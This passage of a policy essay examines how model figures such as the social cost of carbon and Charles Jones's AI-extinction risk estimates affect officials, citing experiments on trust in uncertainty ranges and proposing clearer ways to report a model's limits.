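Pindyck still saw a case for cutting emissions, as insurance against a catastrophe that he thought the models couldn't analyse. He proposed that economists and climate scientists agree on plausible probabilities and sizes for such an outcome, as analysts had done for nuclear war. He also cited one of his own articles among those supporting a carbon tax that starts at about the official $21 or $33. Opponents of the official figure mostly left this out. The Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group, quoted his criticism of the damage function to argue against the government's estimates. Resources' *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon*, a reply from economists who took his critique seriously, criticised opponents of climate policy for misinterpreting his conclusions.

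### The replies

Metcalf and Stock accept much of what Pindyck says about uncertainty and expect the uncertainty to last, but they reply that officials have to decide anyway. An agency that leaves carbon out of a cost-benefit analysis in effect values it at zero, which is almost certainly wrong and which a court had already rejected.

Metcalf and Stock considered five alternatives to using the models, including ignoring the value, letting each agency calculate its own, and asking experts. *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy* (2015), their summary of an earlier version of the analysis, reports that each alternative failed several tests, such as whether outsiders could reproduce the result and whether a court might find it arbitrary. Pindyck answers that the equations are only the modeller's opinion in another form. That is largely true of the damage function at high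 temperatures, but critics can change an equation and see how the result changes, as he did, which they can't do with a panel's average guess.

The models have also improved since Pindyck wrote. The economist Maureen Cropper, a reviewer in EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), called the 2023 report a "huge advance", partly because it gives probabilities for future population, GDP and emissions. EPA also replaced the old damage functions with new ones. These changes answer some of Pindyck's criticism, but no study can draw on observations of an economy at 5°C or more of warming. Pindyck seems right that a single figure is far too exact, but for rules with a modest effect on emissions, leaving it out seems worse than using it, as Metcalf and Stock argue.

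The second Trump administration chose to leave out the social cost of carbon. An executive order of January 2025 disbanded the working group, and Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, told agencies how to limit their analysis of emissions. Argus Media reports that he expected the circumstances requiring a dollar value to be "few to none". In those cases, agencies were to do the minimum and count only domestic effects unless the law required more. The stated reason was that the uncertainties "are too great". NHTSA had made a similar argument in 2006, and the Ninth Circuit rejected NHTSA's argument because the rule's challengers showed a range of published estimates that were all above zero.

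### What the number changed

The Congressional Research Service (2017) listed the federal actions that had used the social cost of carbon, but warned that the list could include both the proposed and final versions of the same rule. Such a list shows that agencies used the figure in their calculations, but not whether it affected their decisions.

Hahn and Ritz (2015), in *Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?*, examined every economically significant federal regulation since 2008 to see whether putting a value on carbon changed how the agency's preferred policy compared with doing nothing. In general it didn't, even for rules aimed at carbon dioxide. They concluded there was "little evidence" that the social cost of carbon had affected the choice of policy.

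This is the best evidence available, and it suggests that the number mostly supported decisions that other benefits already justified. But a rule can pass a cost-benefit test with or without a carbon value and still be stricter because of it. When an agency tightens a standard until costs equal benefits, as NHTSA did, even 15 cents a gallon could change where it stops. The study also predates the $190 value, which on the same conversion comes to about $2.10 a gallon. We also can't tell from regulatory files what officials would have decided with a different number, and experiments are an easier way to learn that.

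The clearest effect was in court. In June 2014 a federal judge in Colorado rescinded a lease that would have let Arch Coal expand mining in a national forest. The Bureau of Land Management had counted the lease's economic benefits but said it had no standard way to measure the harm from its emissions. The judge pointed to the working group's figure and called the decision to leave it out "arbitrary and capricious". The figure mattered because its existence removed the bureau's excuse for not counting the harm, and it would have done so whether it was $21 or $42.

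### What carries over to AI

Models of AI risk have the same weak points as climate models. Jones's spending model has as little evidence for its estimate of how much money improves safety as DICE has for its estimate of damage at 7°C. The discount rate can change the answer as much as any fact about the technology. Jones also counts only American lives, about 4 percent of the world's. US administrations disagreed about the same choice, whether to count only domestic harm, when they set the social cost of carbon.

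The comparison with AI fails in one important respect. An agency can calculate fairly well how many tonnes of carbon dioxide a fuel standard will save, and the dispute is about what each tonne is worth. For AI, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth about $3.4 billion at the value Jones puts on American lives, but nobody can measure how much a safety rule would lower that risk. The working group also meant its values only for rules with small, "marginal" effects on world emissions. A reporting rule for AI companies might be similarly marginal, but a decision about whether to build a technology that might kill everyone is not.

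The legal position also differs, because no law or White House order yet obliges a US agency to use a model of AI risk, and a challenger has no official value to cite. Jones's figures have therefore reached the public through talks, articles and campaigns, without the formal revisions and court cases that tested the carbon figure. An agency could still repeat NHTSA's mistake by counting what a safety rule costs companies but assigning no value to reducing the risk of catastrophe. Anyone who challenged an AI rule on those grounds would have to rely on hazard rates that their author calls made up, whereas critics of NHTSA's rule could cite 28 peer-reviewed studies of what a ton of carbon costs.

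## How officials and other readers respond to model results

Experimenters test how numbers affect people's decisions by randomly giving similar people different information and comparing their responses. The experiments described here used a meaningless equation, unemployment figures, and the results of programmes such as school meals and tax reminders. None of them used a model of AI risk, so applying their results to figures like Jones's requires a further inference.

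### One equation and many

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether meaningless mathematics impresses readers. He had moved from pure mathematics to social science and suspected that people there admired equations too much to question them. He recruited 200 Americans online who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one about how a criminal record affects job seekers. He added a sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects" to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The equation in that sentence came from an unrelated study of reaction times, and its symbols matched nothing in either abstract.

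Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. The table shows how many more points they gave to the abstract with the equation. The last column is a new calculation from Eriksson's averages and standard deviations.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
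| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The equation's overall advantage is modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. Experience of reading research did not reduce the effect. Participants with over 100 research reports behind them favoured the equation at least as strongly as less experienced readers, whose total was somewhere from 10 to 100. Eriksson reports that the equation did not impress people with medical degrees, but there were only 16 of them, too few to support a conclusion.

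He thinks people without mathematical training can't judge an equation and so give it the benefit of the doubt. He acknowledges that he didn't test this, and people who choose different degrees differ in other ways too. His participants also had little reason to look closely, because he paid them 50 cents for about five minutes' work. A minister with an economist on the staff is better able to check an equation than they were, though a journalist on a deadline may not be.

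Papers full of equations seem to attract fewer readers. Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, counted the equations in 649 papers that three leading ecology and evolution journals published in 1998, then checked how often other scientists had cited each paper by May 2011. Each additional equation per page of main text was associated with 28 percent fewer citations overall and 35 percent fewer from nontheoretical papers.

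This is a correlation, and the equations may not be the cause. Papers with more equations tend to be more theoretical, and biologists who do experiments might cite theoretical papers less even if they contained no equations. Fawcett and Higginson also report that equations in an appendix have no effect on citations. Their estimate is close to zero, but its confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer citations to 52 percent more, so equations in an appendix could still have a large effect.

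The two studies are compatible, because people can admire a paper without using it. They also suggest how a model's result can gain authority among people who haven't read its equations. Most people who came across Jones's one-in-three figure in 2026 saw no equations, only a percentage and perhaps the words "with log utility". Technical words might impress some readers as Eriksson's equation did, but he didn't test that.

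### Whether a range costs trust

Analysts who leave out a margin of error sometimes fear that including one would make readers trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether it does on 5,780 people in four online experiments and a trial on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Some participants saw only that figure, some also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal warning. The difference between the first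 two averages was small enough to be due to chance.

Across the four online experiments, a numerical range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and a verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people who produced the number fell by only 0.03 with a range and by 0.21 with a verbal warning. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, a note for people who work on forecasts about AI, describes the small loss of confidence in the number as the right response because the number is uncertain.

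The format of the range also mattered. In the third experiment, a news article reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. This very wide range didn't noticeably reduce trust when it appeared next to the central figure. When van der Bles and colleagues wrote the same range as "±99,000", or left out the central figure, trust fell by about half a point. Calling the figure "estimated" had no effect on trust, but it also didn't convey that the figure was uncertain.

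In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues gave some people a range half as wide as the real one and others a range twice as wide. The width made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. If readers notice that there is a range but not how wide it is, an analyst who gives a falsely narrow range will seem about as candid as one who gives an honest wide one.

These experiments dealt with official statistics about the present or recent past. A range that reflected the uncertainty in Jones's one-in-three figure would run from zero to more than 60 percent, depending on the yearly hazard and γ. Readers might correctly conclude from it that the model can't determine how much risk is worth taking. A modeller who wants people to use the figure therefore has more to lose by printing the range than a statistics office does.

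### How officials learn from studies

Officials might read numbers more carefully than the public does, because it is part of their job. Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested this in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* on 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops or headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers (programme officers and mid-level staff in government ministries), and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers.

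Participants first said how much they expected a programme of cash payments or school meals to raise school enrolment. They did this by spreading probability over a range of possible effects, which also showed how sure they were. They then saw hypothetical results from new studies and gave their revised beliefs. Vivalt and Coville measured how far each person moved with a number k:

new belief = old belief + k × (new result − old belief).

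k is 0 for someone who ignores the new result and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. The ideal k depends on how precise the result is compared with the person's earlier belief, as in Karnofsky's formula for charities. Suppose an official expects a gain of 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds 4. If the study's standard error is 1, k should be 0.5 and the official should now expect a gain of 3 points. If the standard error is 2, k should be 0.2 and the new estimate should be 2.4. An official who ignores the standard error changes their estimate by the same amount in both cases.

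Vivalt and Coville report two biases. People changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad news, and they paid too little attention to the width of confidence intervals. In a simulation with six new studies, someone with both biases expects a gain of 4.5 points, while an unbiased person expects 4.1. The biased person is also overconfident, with a 95 percent interval 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

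The evidence that people neglect confidence intervals is mixed. Only one of the three main tests gave a statistically significant result, and in another the estimate was in the opposite direction. Separate estimates of the typical person's bias gave clearer evidence of neglect. The data were also noisy. Only 55 percent of the values of k were between 0 and 1, which means that many people moved away from the new result or overshot it. Some of them may have struggled with the on-screen sliders.

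Participants took uncertainty into account when they had money to allocate. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 of them to divide a small sum between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide confidence intervals for cash transfers gave that programme 8.4 percentage points less; the average share was 36.4 percent. On a rough calculation, they would have given 14.5 points less if they had read the intervals correctly, so they seem to have reacted too weakly to the uncertainty.

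Before seeing any results, policymakers expected larger benefits than researchers did and were more certain about them, although they said they knew less about the programmes. But Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in how the two groups learned from new results. The sample included so few policymakers that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but it provides no evidence that officials misread confidence intervals more than researchers do.

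The way an analyst presents precision also affects how people respond to a result. In a follow-up with members of the public, people valued a result more when it came with a 99 percent confidence interval than with a 95 percent interval containing the same information. They responded more sensibly to sample sizes, perhaps because it is easier to understand that a study of 2,000 people is more informative than a study of 200.

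### Mayors who acted on research

Surveys like this one can't show whether officials would change a policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) studied that question in Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over local services and taxes.

In one experiment, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, held tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. They could give up some of the tickets to learn what a study of early childhood programmes had found, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Officials who learned the result moved their beliefs towards it, and they moved further when the study was large. About a quarter didn't change their beliefs at all.

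Hjort and colleagues calculated that the officials responded less to sample size than they should have, which supports Vivalt and Coville's finding on precision. But Hjort's team found no sign that officials favoured good news or read results in a way that confirmed their existing beliefs, though they warn that their data could not measure these biases precisely. The evidence that officials favour good news therefore looks weaker than the evidence that they underreact to uncertainty.

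The influence of existing opinions is also unclear. Van der Bles and colleagues found that people with positive attitudes to immigration trusted migration statistics more, but that these attitudes didn't change how people responded to a range. In earlier research they cite, Americans' views on climate change and gun laws did affect how people interpreted an ambiguous range. Some officials already have strong opinions about extinction from AI, and neither the Brazilian programmes nor the British statistics closely match that subject.

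The second experiment in Brazil measured what mayors did. At a convention in 2016, Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described several randomised trials in which such letters had increased payment. About 38 percent of the invited mayors came. When municipalities were surveyed 15 to 24 months later, 32 percent of the control group sent the letters, and attending the session had raised that probability by 10 percentage points. Averaged over all invited mayors, including those who did not attend, the increase was about 4 points.

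This is good evidence that officials sometimes act on research, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The letters were cheap, simple and already well tested, and an organisation that the mayors trusted ran the convention. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation without any evidence might have worked just as well. If so, the numbers had little influence on the mayors, who were following the advice of people they trusted.

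### Weak sensitivity to size

In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked whether officials value a programme more when it achieves more. In 2021, 192 federal employees from 22 US agencies took part, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*.

The officials' valuations had an elasticity of 0.33, so a 10 percent larger impact raised the value they placed on a programme by about 3.3 percent. At that rate, officials would value a programme with twice the impact only about 26 percent more. Members of the public were even less sensitive to impact, with an elasticity of 0.21.

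At least part of this insensitivity came from the difficulty of comparing programmes. Toma and Bell also tested two aids that made the same information easier to use, one by showing programmes side by side and the other by combining several features of a programme's impact into one measure. The aids raised the officials' elasticity by 0.20, to about 0.53, without giving them any new reason to believe the claims. Some of the insensitivity might have been reasonable, because someone who doubts large claims, as Karnofsky recommended, should not value a programme twice as much just because a report says it does twice as much good.

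Combining several quantities into a single number hides the assumptions behind each of them, but it can also help officials notice that one programme does far more good than another. Knowledge of the subject seems to help too. In the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, officials who knew the programme area were more sensitive to impact, while those who reported experience with evaluation were not. Skill with statistics may therefore be a poor substitute for knowledge of AI when an official reads a model of its risks.

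### Three kinds of use

Researchers who study how governments use evidence usually distinguish three kinds of use. In instrumental use, a result changes a decision. In conceptual use, it changes how people understand a problem, perhaps without affecting any particular decision. In symbolic use, people cite it to defend a decision they have already made or would have made anyway.

The Brazilian mayors who began sending reminder letters because of the trials used research instrumentally. The congressmen who cited rival studies of cocaine policy seem to have used them symbolically, since each chose the study that supported his side. Jones used his own model conceptually when he concluded from it that his preferences were nothing like log utility.

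Experiments mostly measure instrumental use, because the experimenter chooses the number and the participant has no earlier decision to defend. Conceptual use is harder to measure because it can take years and involve many sources. Hjort and colleagues note that research may influence policy by gradually changing how people think, which their experiments could not capture. Even instrumental use has had little study outside experiments. Michelle Rao, an economist at the London School of Economics, writes in a working paper that researchers had not yet rigorously studied how programme evaluation results relate to decisions such as spending.

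A citation in an official document doesn't show how officials used a model's result. The list of federal rules using the social cost of carbon had the same problem. If a finance ministry cited Jones's estimate that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP on AI safety, the minister might have used the estimate to set the budget, or an official might have added it after the minister had chosen the amount.

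One way to tell whether an official relied on a model or used it symbolically is to see how the official responds when its result changes. In Jones's spending model, counting the cost in every year appears to reduce the baseline spending from 15.8 percent of GDP to zero. An official who had relied on the model would at least have to reconsider the budget, while one who had used it symbolically could look for another study.

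### Officials and models of AI risk

An official who read Jones's paper on the one-in-three figure would face a problem that didn't arise in these experiments. A trial of school meals estimates a real effect, so it makes sense for officials to move their beliefs partway towards the result. The one-in-three figure is a level of tolerable risk and contains no information about how likely extinction is. An official who thought the chance of extinction was 1 percent, read "33 percent" and settled on 10 would be treating the figure like a trial result.

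Officials who know little about AI may be especially easy to influence. Someone who is unsure should give new evidence more weight, and in Vivalt and Coville's experiment, people who were less familiar with a programme typically moved further towards the new result. But the policymakers in the experiment were surer of their beliefs than the researchers were, despite knowing less, so officials who know little may still be hard to influence.

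Even an official who reads confidence intervals correctly would get limited help from them in judging Jones's model. The intervals in these experiments mostly reflected chance variation in samples, whereas the main uncertainty in the model is about its inputs and equations.

Toma and Bell's result suggests that an estimate's influence on officials may grow much more slowly than its size. If their elasticity of 0.33 applied to claims about AI, a number ten times as large would carry only about twice as much weight. Corrections would also have a limited effect. CEPS's correction reduced the estimated cost of the EU's AI Act from €31 billion to about €3 billion, but an official who responded at that rate would still give the corrected figure almost half the weight of the original. Applying the result to AI goes well beyond the ordinary government programmes Toma and Bell tested, so the exact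 fraction is unreliable.

A more direct experiment would be fairly easy to design using Jones's table, which gives a tolerable total risk of 33 percent when γ is 1 and 4 percent when γ is 2, with the same AI in both cases. An experimenter could show each result to a random half of a group of officials, including the assumptions for only some of them, and then ask how likely AI is to cause extinction. Neither result estimates that likelihood, so any difference between the answers would show how often officials mistake a tolerable-risk figure for a forecast. The experimenter could also ask how much the government should spend on safety, to see whether the mistake affects policy.

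To study symbolic use, the experimenter could reverse the order and have officials first recommend faster or slower development of AI, then see both results and choose one to quote in a memo defending their recommendation. It isn't obvious which they would pick, since an opponent of superintelligence, Miotti, publicised the higher figure in 2026.

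## Ways of reporting a model that keep its limits visible

Modellers can't control how others repeat their figures, but they can choose what to publish alongside the figures. Philosophers, government analysts and psychologists have proposed several ways to make a number's weaknesses easier to see. Only one of the practices described here, writing a numerical range next to a verbal probability, has clear support from experiments.

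### Grading where a number came from

In 1990 the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a notation called NUSAP, which stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three are familiar from any scientific measurement. According to guidance from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, assessment is an expert's judgement of how reliable the number is, and pedigree is a systematic evaluation of how people produced it. Analysts often score pedigree from 0, for crude speculation, to 4, for a large set of direct measurements.

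The table shows grades for the main inputs behind Jones's one-in-three figure. The grades are illustrative, and another assessor might change some of them by a point.

| Input | Jones's value | Pedigree | Reason for the grade | Total risk with other values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly hazard | 1% | 0 | He made it up | 50% at a hazard of 0.5%, none at 2% |
| Growth with AI | 10% a year | 1 | An optimistic forecast | None at 5%, 50% at 20% |
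| Risk aversion (γ) | 1 | 2 | Many studies, which disagree | 20% at 1.1, 4% at 2 |
| Value of a year of life | 6 years of consumption | 2 | Good data, but only on small risks | 50% at 3 years, 10% at 9 |

An input is most dangerous when it has a low grade and a large effect on the result. NUSAP's users plot grade against effect in a "diagnostic diagram". The hazard would be in the worst corner, and growth would be close to it. Analysts can also carry grades through a calculation, but averaging them would hide the problem. The four grades above average 1.25, which seems poor but usable, even though the result depends heavily on an input graded zero.

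*Towards a Synthesis*, a 2003 paper, describes three case studies of NUSAP and argues that quantitative techniques alone give only a partial view of uncertainty. Such case studies can show that analysts are able to use the method, but showing that officials make better decisions with it would require a comparison with ordinary reporting.

### Auditing the whole calculation

Andrea Saltelli, a statistician with long experience in sensitivity analysis, and several colleagues developed a broader check called sensitivity auditing. The auditor varies the inputs but also asks why someone built the model, who benefits from its result, and which assumptions are unstated. One rule is to check whether the modeller has understated the uncertainty of the inputs to keep the answer from becoming uselessly vague. Another is to ask whether the calculation, even if correct, answers the right question.

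*Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) is a manifesto with similar ideas, published during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its 22 signatories, including Ravetz and the historian Theodore Porter, asked modellers to examine their assumptions, resist needless complexity, disclose the values in their choices, consider how people will use the result, and admit what they don't know.

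Their example of needless complexity is a US Department of Energy model of the nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain. It had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters, and regulators wanted it to predict safety for a million years. But the time water would take to seep down to the waste was uncertain by a factor of a thousand, so the rest of the detail hardly mattered.

"Five ways to ensure that models serve society: a manifesto" recommends testing a model's assumptions by varying everything uncertain in the model at the same time. When three of its authors did this for forecasts of how much land farmers will irrigate, the estimates varied more than fivefold.

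The same exercise is easy with Jones's running-time model. Keeping log utility, we can set the yearly hazard at 0.5, 1 or 2 percent, growth at 5, 10 or 20 percent, and the value of a year of life at 3, 6 or 9 years of consumption, which gives 27 combinations. In a new calculation with his formula, the planner refuses the AI in seven of them. The planner accepts a total risk of about 10 percent in three, about 33 percent in five, and between 42 and 60 percent in the remaining 12. With γ at 2, the planner accepts no more than 10 percent in any of the 27. Reporting these results would show readers that the one-in-three figure depends heavily on the inputs, while the effect of γ holds across the whole range.

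The manifesto relies on voluntary good behaviour, and its reception is little evidence of whether it worked. The Open University of Catalonia (UOC, 2020) reported around 1,000 supportive tweets and some criticism from modellers. Saltelli said he had expected more criticism, because many modellers are committed to building bigger models.

### Rules for government analysts

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews major regulations for the White House, can enforce such practices. Its Circular A-4 of 2003 sets out how agencies should analyse costs and benefits. For rules with economic effects of more than $1 billion a year, it requires a formal analysis of the probabilities of different outcomes. OMB can return a rule to an agency if the analysis isn't good enough.

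The $1 billion requirement is back in force after a short interruption. The Biden administration replaced the circular in November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. That month, the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) required OMB to bring back the 2003 text, which it did in February. Dudley used to run the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews regulations. In *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025), she supported some of the 2023 changes but thought others would steer results towards the administration's preferences.

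Requiring agencies to analyse uncertainty achieves little if nobody has time to read the analysis. OIRA's October 2025 memo *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* notes that Circular A-4 encourages agencies to quantify a rule's effects but also lets them consider effects they can only describe. The memo tells agencies to quantify when they can. It also limits most reviews of deregulation to 28 days instead of the usual 90, or to 14 days when an agency is repealing a rule it considers plainly unlawful. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) objects that this leaves OIRA practically no time to examine the economics.

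When OMB introduced the $1 billion threshold, the Center for Effective Government's *OMB Finalizes Changes to Regulatory Decision-Making* called it "seemingly arbitrary" and a way to make regulation harder. An AI safety rule could easily reach it. At the value Jones puts on American lives, a rule that lowered the yearly chance of extinction by one in 3.4 million would be worth $1 billion a year. The agency would then need probabilities for something that has never happened, and could invent them.

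Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) proposes separate guidance for catastrophic risks whose likelihood nobody can quantify. The proposal borrows from the rules for environmental impact statements, which agencies and courts already know how to apply. It is meant to give such risks a prominent place in the analysis.

The British equivalent was a response to a mistake at the Department for Transport. In October 2012 the department cancelled its decision to let FirstGroup run trains on the West Coast Main Line because officials had miscalculated the financial guarantee bidders had to provide in case their revenue fell short. They had used a model built for another purpose and confused figures that included inflation with figures that didn't. The cancellation cost taxpayers at least £50 million.

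After a government-wide review of important models, the Treasury published the Aqua Book in 2015. It assigns responsibilities to the person who commissions an analysis, the analysts who carry it out, and an assurer who makes sure the checks are adequate. It also distinguishes two checks, both of which the rail model failed: verification that a model's calculations are correct, and validation that the model suits the question.

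Verification might have caught the apparent mismatch in Jones's spending model, which seems to count ten years of safety benefits against one year of costs. Validation would have raised the separate problem that the model assesses human extinction using a value of life inferred from tiny risks. The Aqua Book's effect is hard to measure because departments rarely have reason to announce failures that their checks prevented.

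### Words with numbers beside them

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses words with fixed meanings to express probability. "Likely" means a chance of more than 66 percent, "very likely" more than 90 percent, and "very unlikely" less than 10 percent. The scale lets scientists say something definite without giving a falsely exact number, provided readers know what the words mean.

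In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues asked people to read sentences from an IPCC report and say what probability each one conveyed. Readers put "very likely" well below 90 percent and "very unlikely" well above 10 percent, and giving them the IPCC's table of definitions did not correct this. In 2014 Budescu and a larger team repeated the test with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers' estimates were again too close to 50 percent. When the sentence itself included the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", their answers were closer to the intended meaning, but many still missed it.

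Bonnie Wintle and colleagues measured a similar improvement in 2019 with the scale that American intelligence agencies use. Among 924 participants, about 32 percent of answers matched the official meaning when readers saw only the words, and 66 percent did when the numbers followed in brackets. Putting the numbers in a pop-up or behind a link helped much less. Readers apparently need the definition in the sentence they are reading, so a modeller's footnote or appendix is unlikely to be enough.

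This kind of scale suits only forecasts. If a journalist described Jones's 33 percent as "unlikely", readers would mistake it for a forecast of extinction.

### Rewriting the one-in-three sentence

The sentence "it is optimal to take a one-in-three chance" is easy to misuse because it is complete without its conditions. In 2026 an Argentine outlet removed the words "with log utility" simply by starting the quotation after them. A better sentence would stop making sense if someone cut the conditions out:

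In Charles Jones's model, a planner accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction in exchange for 10 percent growth. This result depends on an invented extinction risk of 1 percent a year. The planner would accept only a 4 percent chance of extinction if extra wealth lost its value faster, and no chance at all if the annual risk were 2 percent.

The striking figure is now in a subordinate clause and the main clause gives the results that contradict it, so someone who stops quoting after "1 percent a year" is left with a fragment. The subject of the subordinate clause is the planner, which makes readers less likely to think that Jones or the public would take the gamble. The new wording also omits "optimal".

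This wording omits the value of life and the 40 years of running the AI, and a journalist could still paraphrase it. It is also 49 words long, compared with eight for the original. A headline writer could use a 16-word version that keeps the hazard but omits γ: "Planner who would take a one-in-three risk of extinction refuses if AI is twice as dangerous."

The rewritten sentence is less memorable, and Jones would probably have reached fewer people with it. That is partly regrettable, because the original made many readers think about how much risk is worth taking. But much of the original's force came from sounding like a verdict on what humanity should do, which the model never supported. Researchers could test whether journalists keep more of the conditions with the new wording by giving them each version and counting the conditions that appear in their articles.

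### When ranges mislead

A range can be as falsely precise as a single number. The manifesto's example is a forecast that Covid-19 would kill 510,000 people in Britain if nobody acted. The modellers' own range was 410,000 to 550,000, but they varied only one parameter to get it. Saltelli and colleagues also point out that the World Health Organization's upper figure of 190,000 deaths in Africa came from raising ten uncertain inputs by an arbitrary 10 percent each. Readers need to know what a range covers, particularly since van der Bles and colleagues found that people barely noticed how wide a range was.

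Jones, Bostrom and Goldman Sachs all published warnings with their figures, and many of the people who quoted the figures left the warnings out. Adding three more pages of caveats probably wouldn't help. It makes more sense to state the number together with the one or two assumptions that could reverse the result, as in the rewritten sentence, and leave the other caveats for specialists.

A more serious objection is that people who want to prevent action can exploit honest uncertainty. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo, "Doubt is our product". For decades cigarette makers demanded more research into whether smoking caused cancer, long after the evidence was strong enough to act on. Every practice described here could help such a company, because it could quote a model's published weaknesses to discredit the model.

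In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a monetary value on reducing fine particles and ozone because, it said, its past estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision" about the pollutants' health effects (EPA, 2026). It made the change in its analysis of a rule on gas turbines. EPA had estimated health benefits of up to $670 million for the rule's 2024 proposal, which had tighter standards, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*.

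Some of the agency's reasons are sound. It had often used a national average benefit for each ton of pollution, which ignores how many people live nearby. But it still put a figure on costs, estimating to three significant figures that the rule would save companies between $33.8 million and $87.0 million at a 3 percent discount rate. That range depends on the agency's guess that companies will build two to four turbines of one type every five years. The same guess determines whether pollution falls. The agency's yearly figures to 2032 add up to a 765-ton decrease in nitrogen oxide emissions with two turbines and a 220-ton increase with four.

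Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (2026) objects that the agency's analysis now focuses only on costs to industry. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a legal commentary, argues that critics exaggerate the consequences. The Clean Air Act tells the agency to set standards without weighing industry's costs against the monetary value of health, and the agency will still report the tons of pollution avoided. That limits the legal effect, but officials comparing the published figures will still see dollar amounts only for industry's costs.

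A wide range with a low pedigree grade would have corrected the false precision without removing the benefits from the comparison. The agency's uneven treatment also suggests a test for doubt that serves an interest, which is whether the doubter holds convenient numbers to the same standard. Tobacco companies demanded near-certainty that cigarettes were harmful but not that they were safe. By the same test, an AI company that rejects a safety rule because Jones invented his hazard rate should be just as sceptical of the 10 percent growth figure that makes the gamble attractive.
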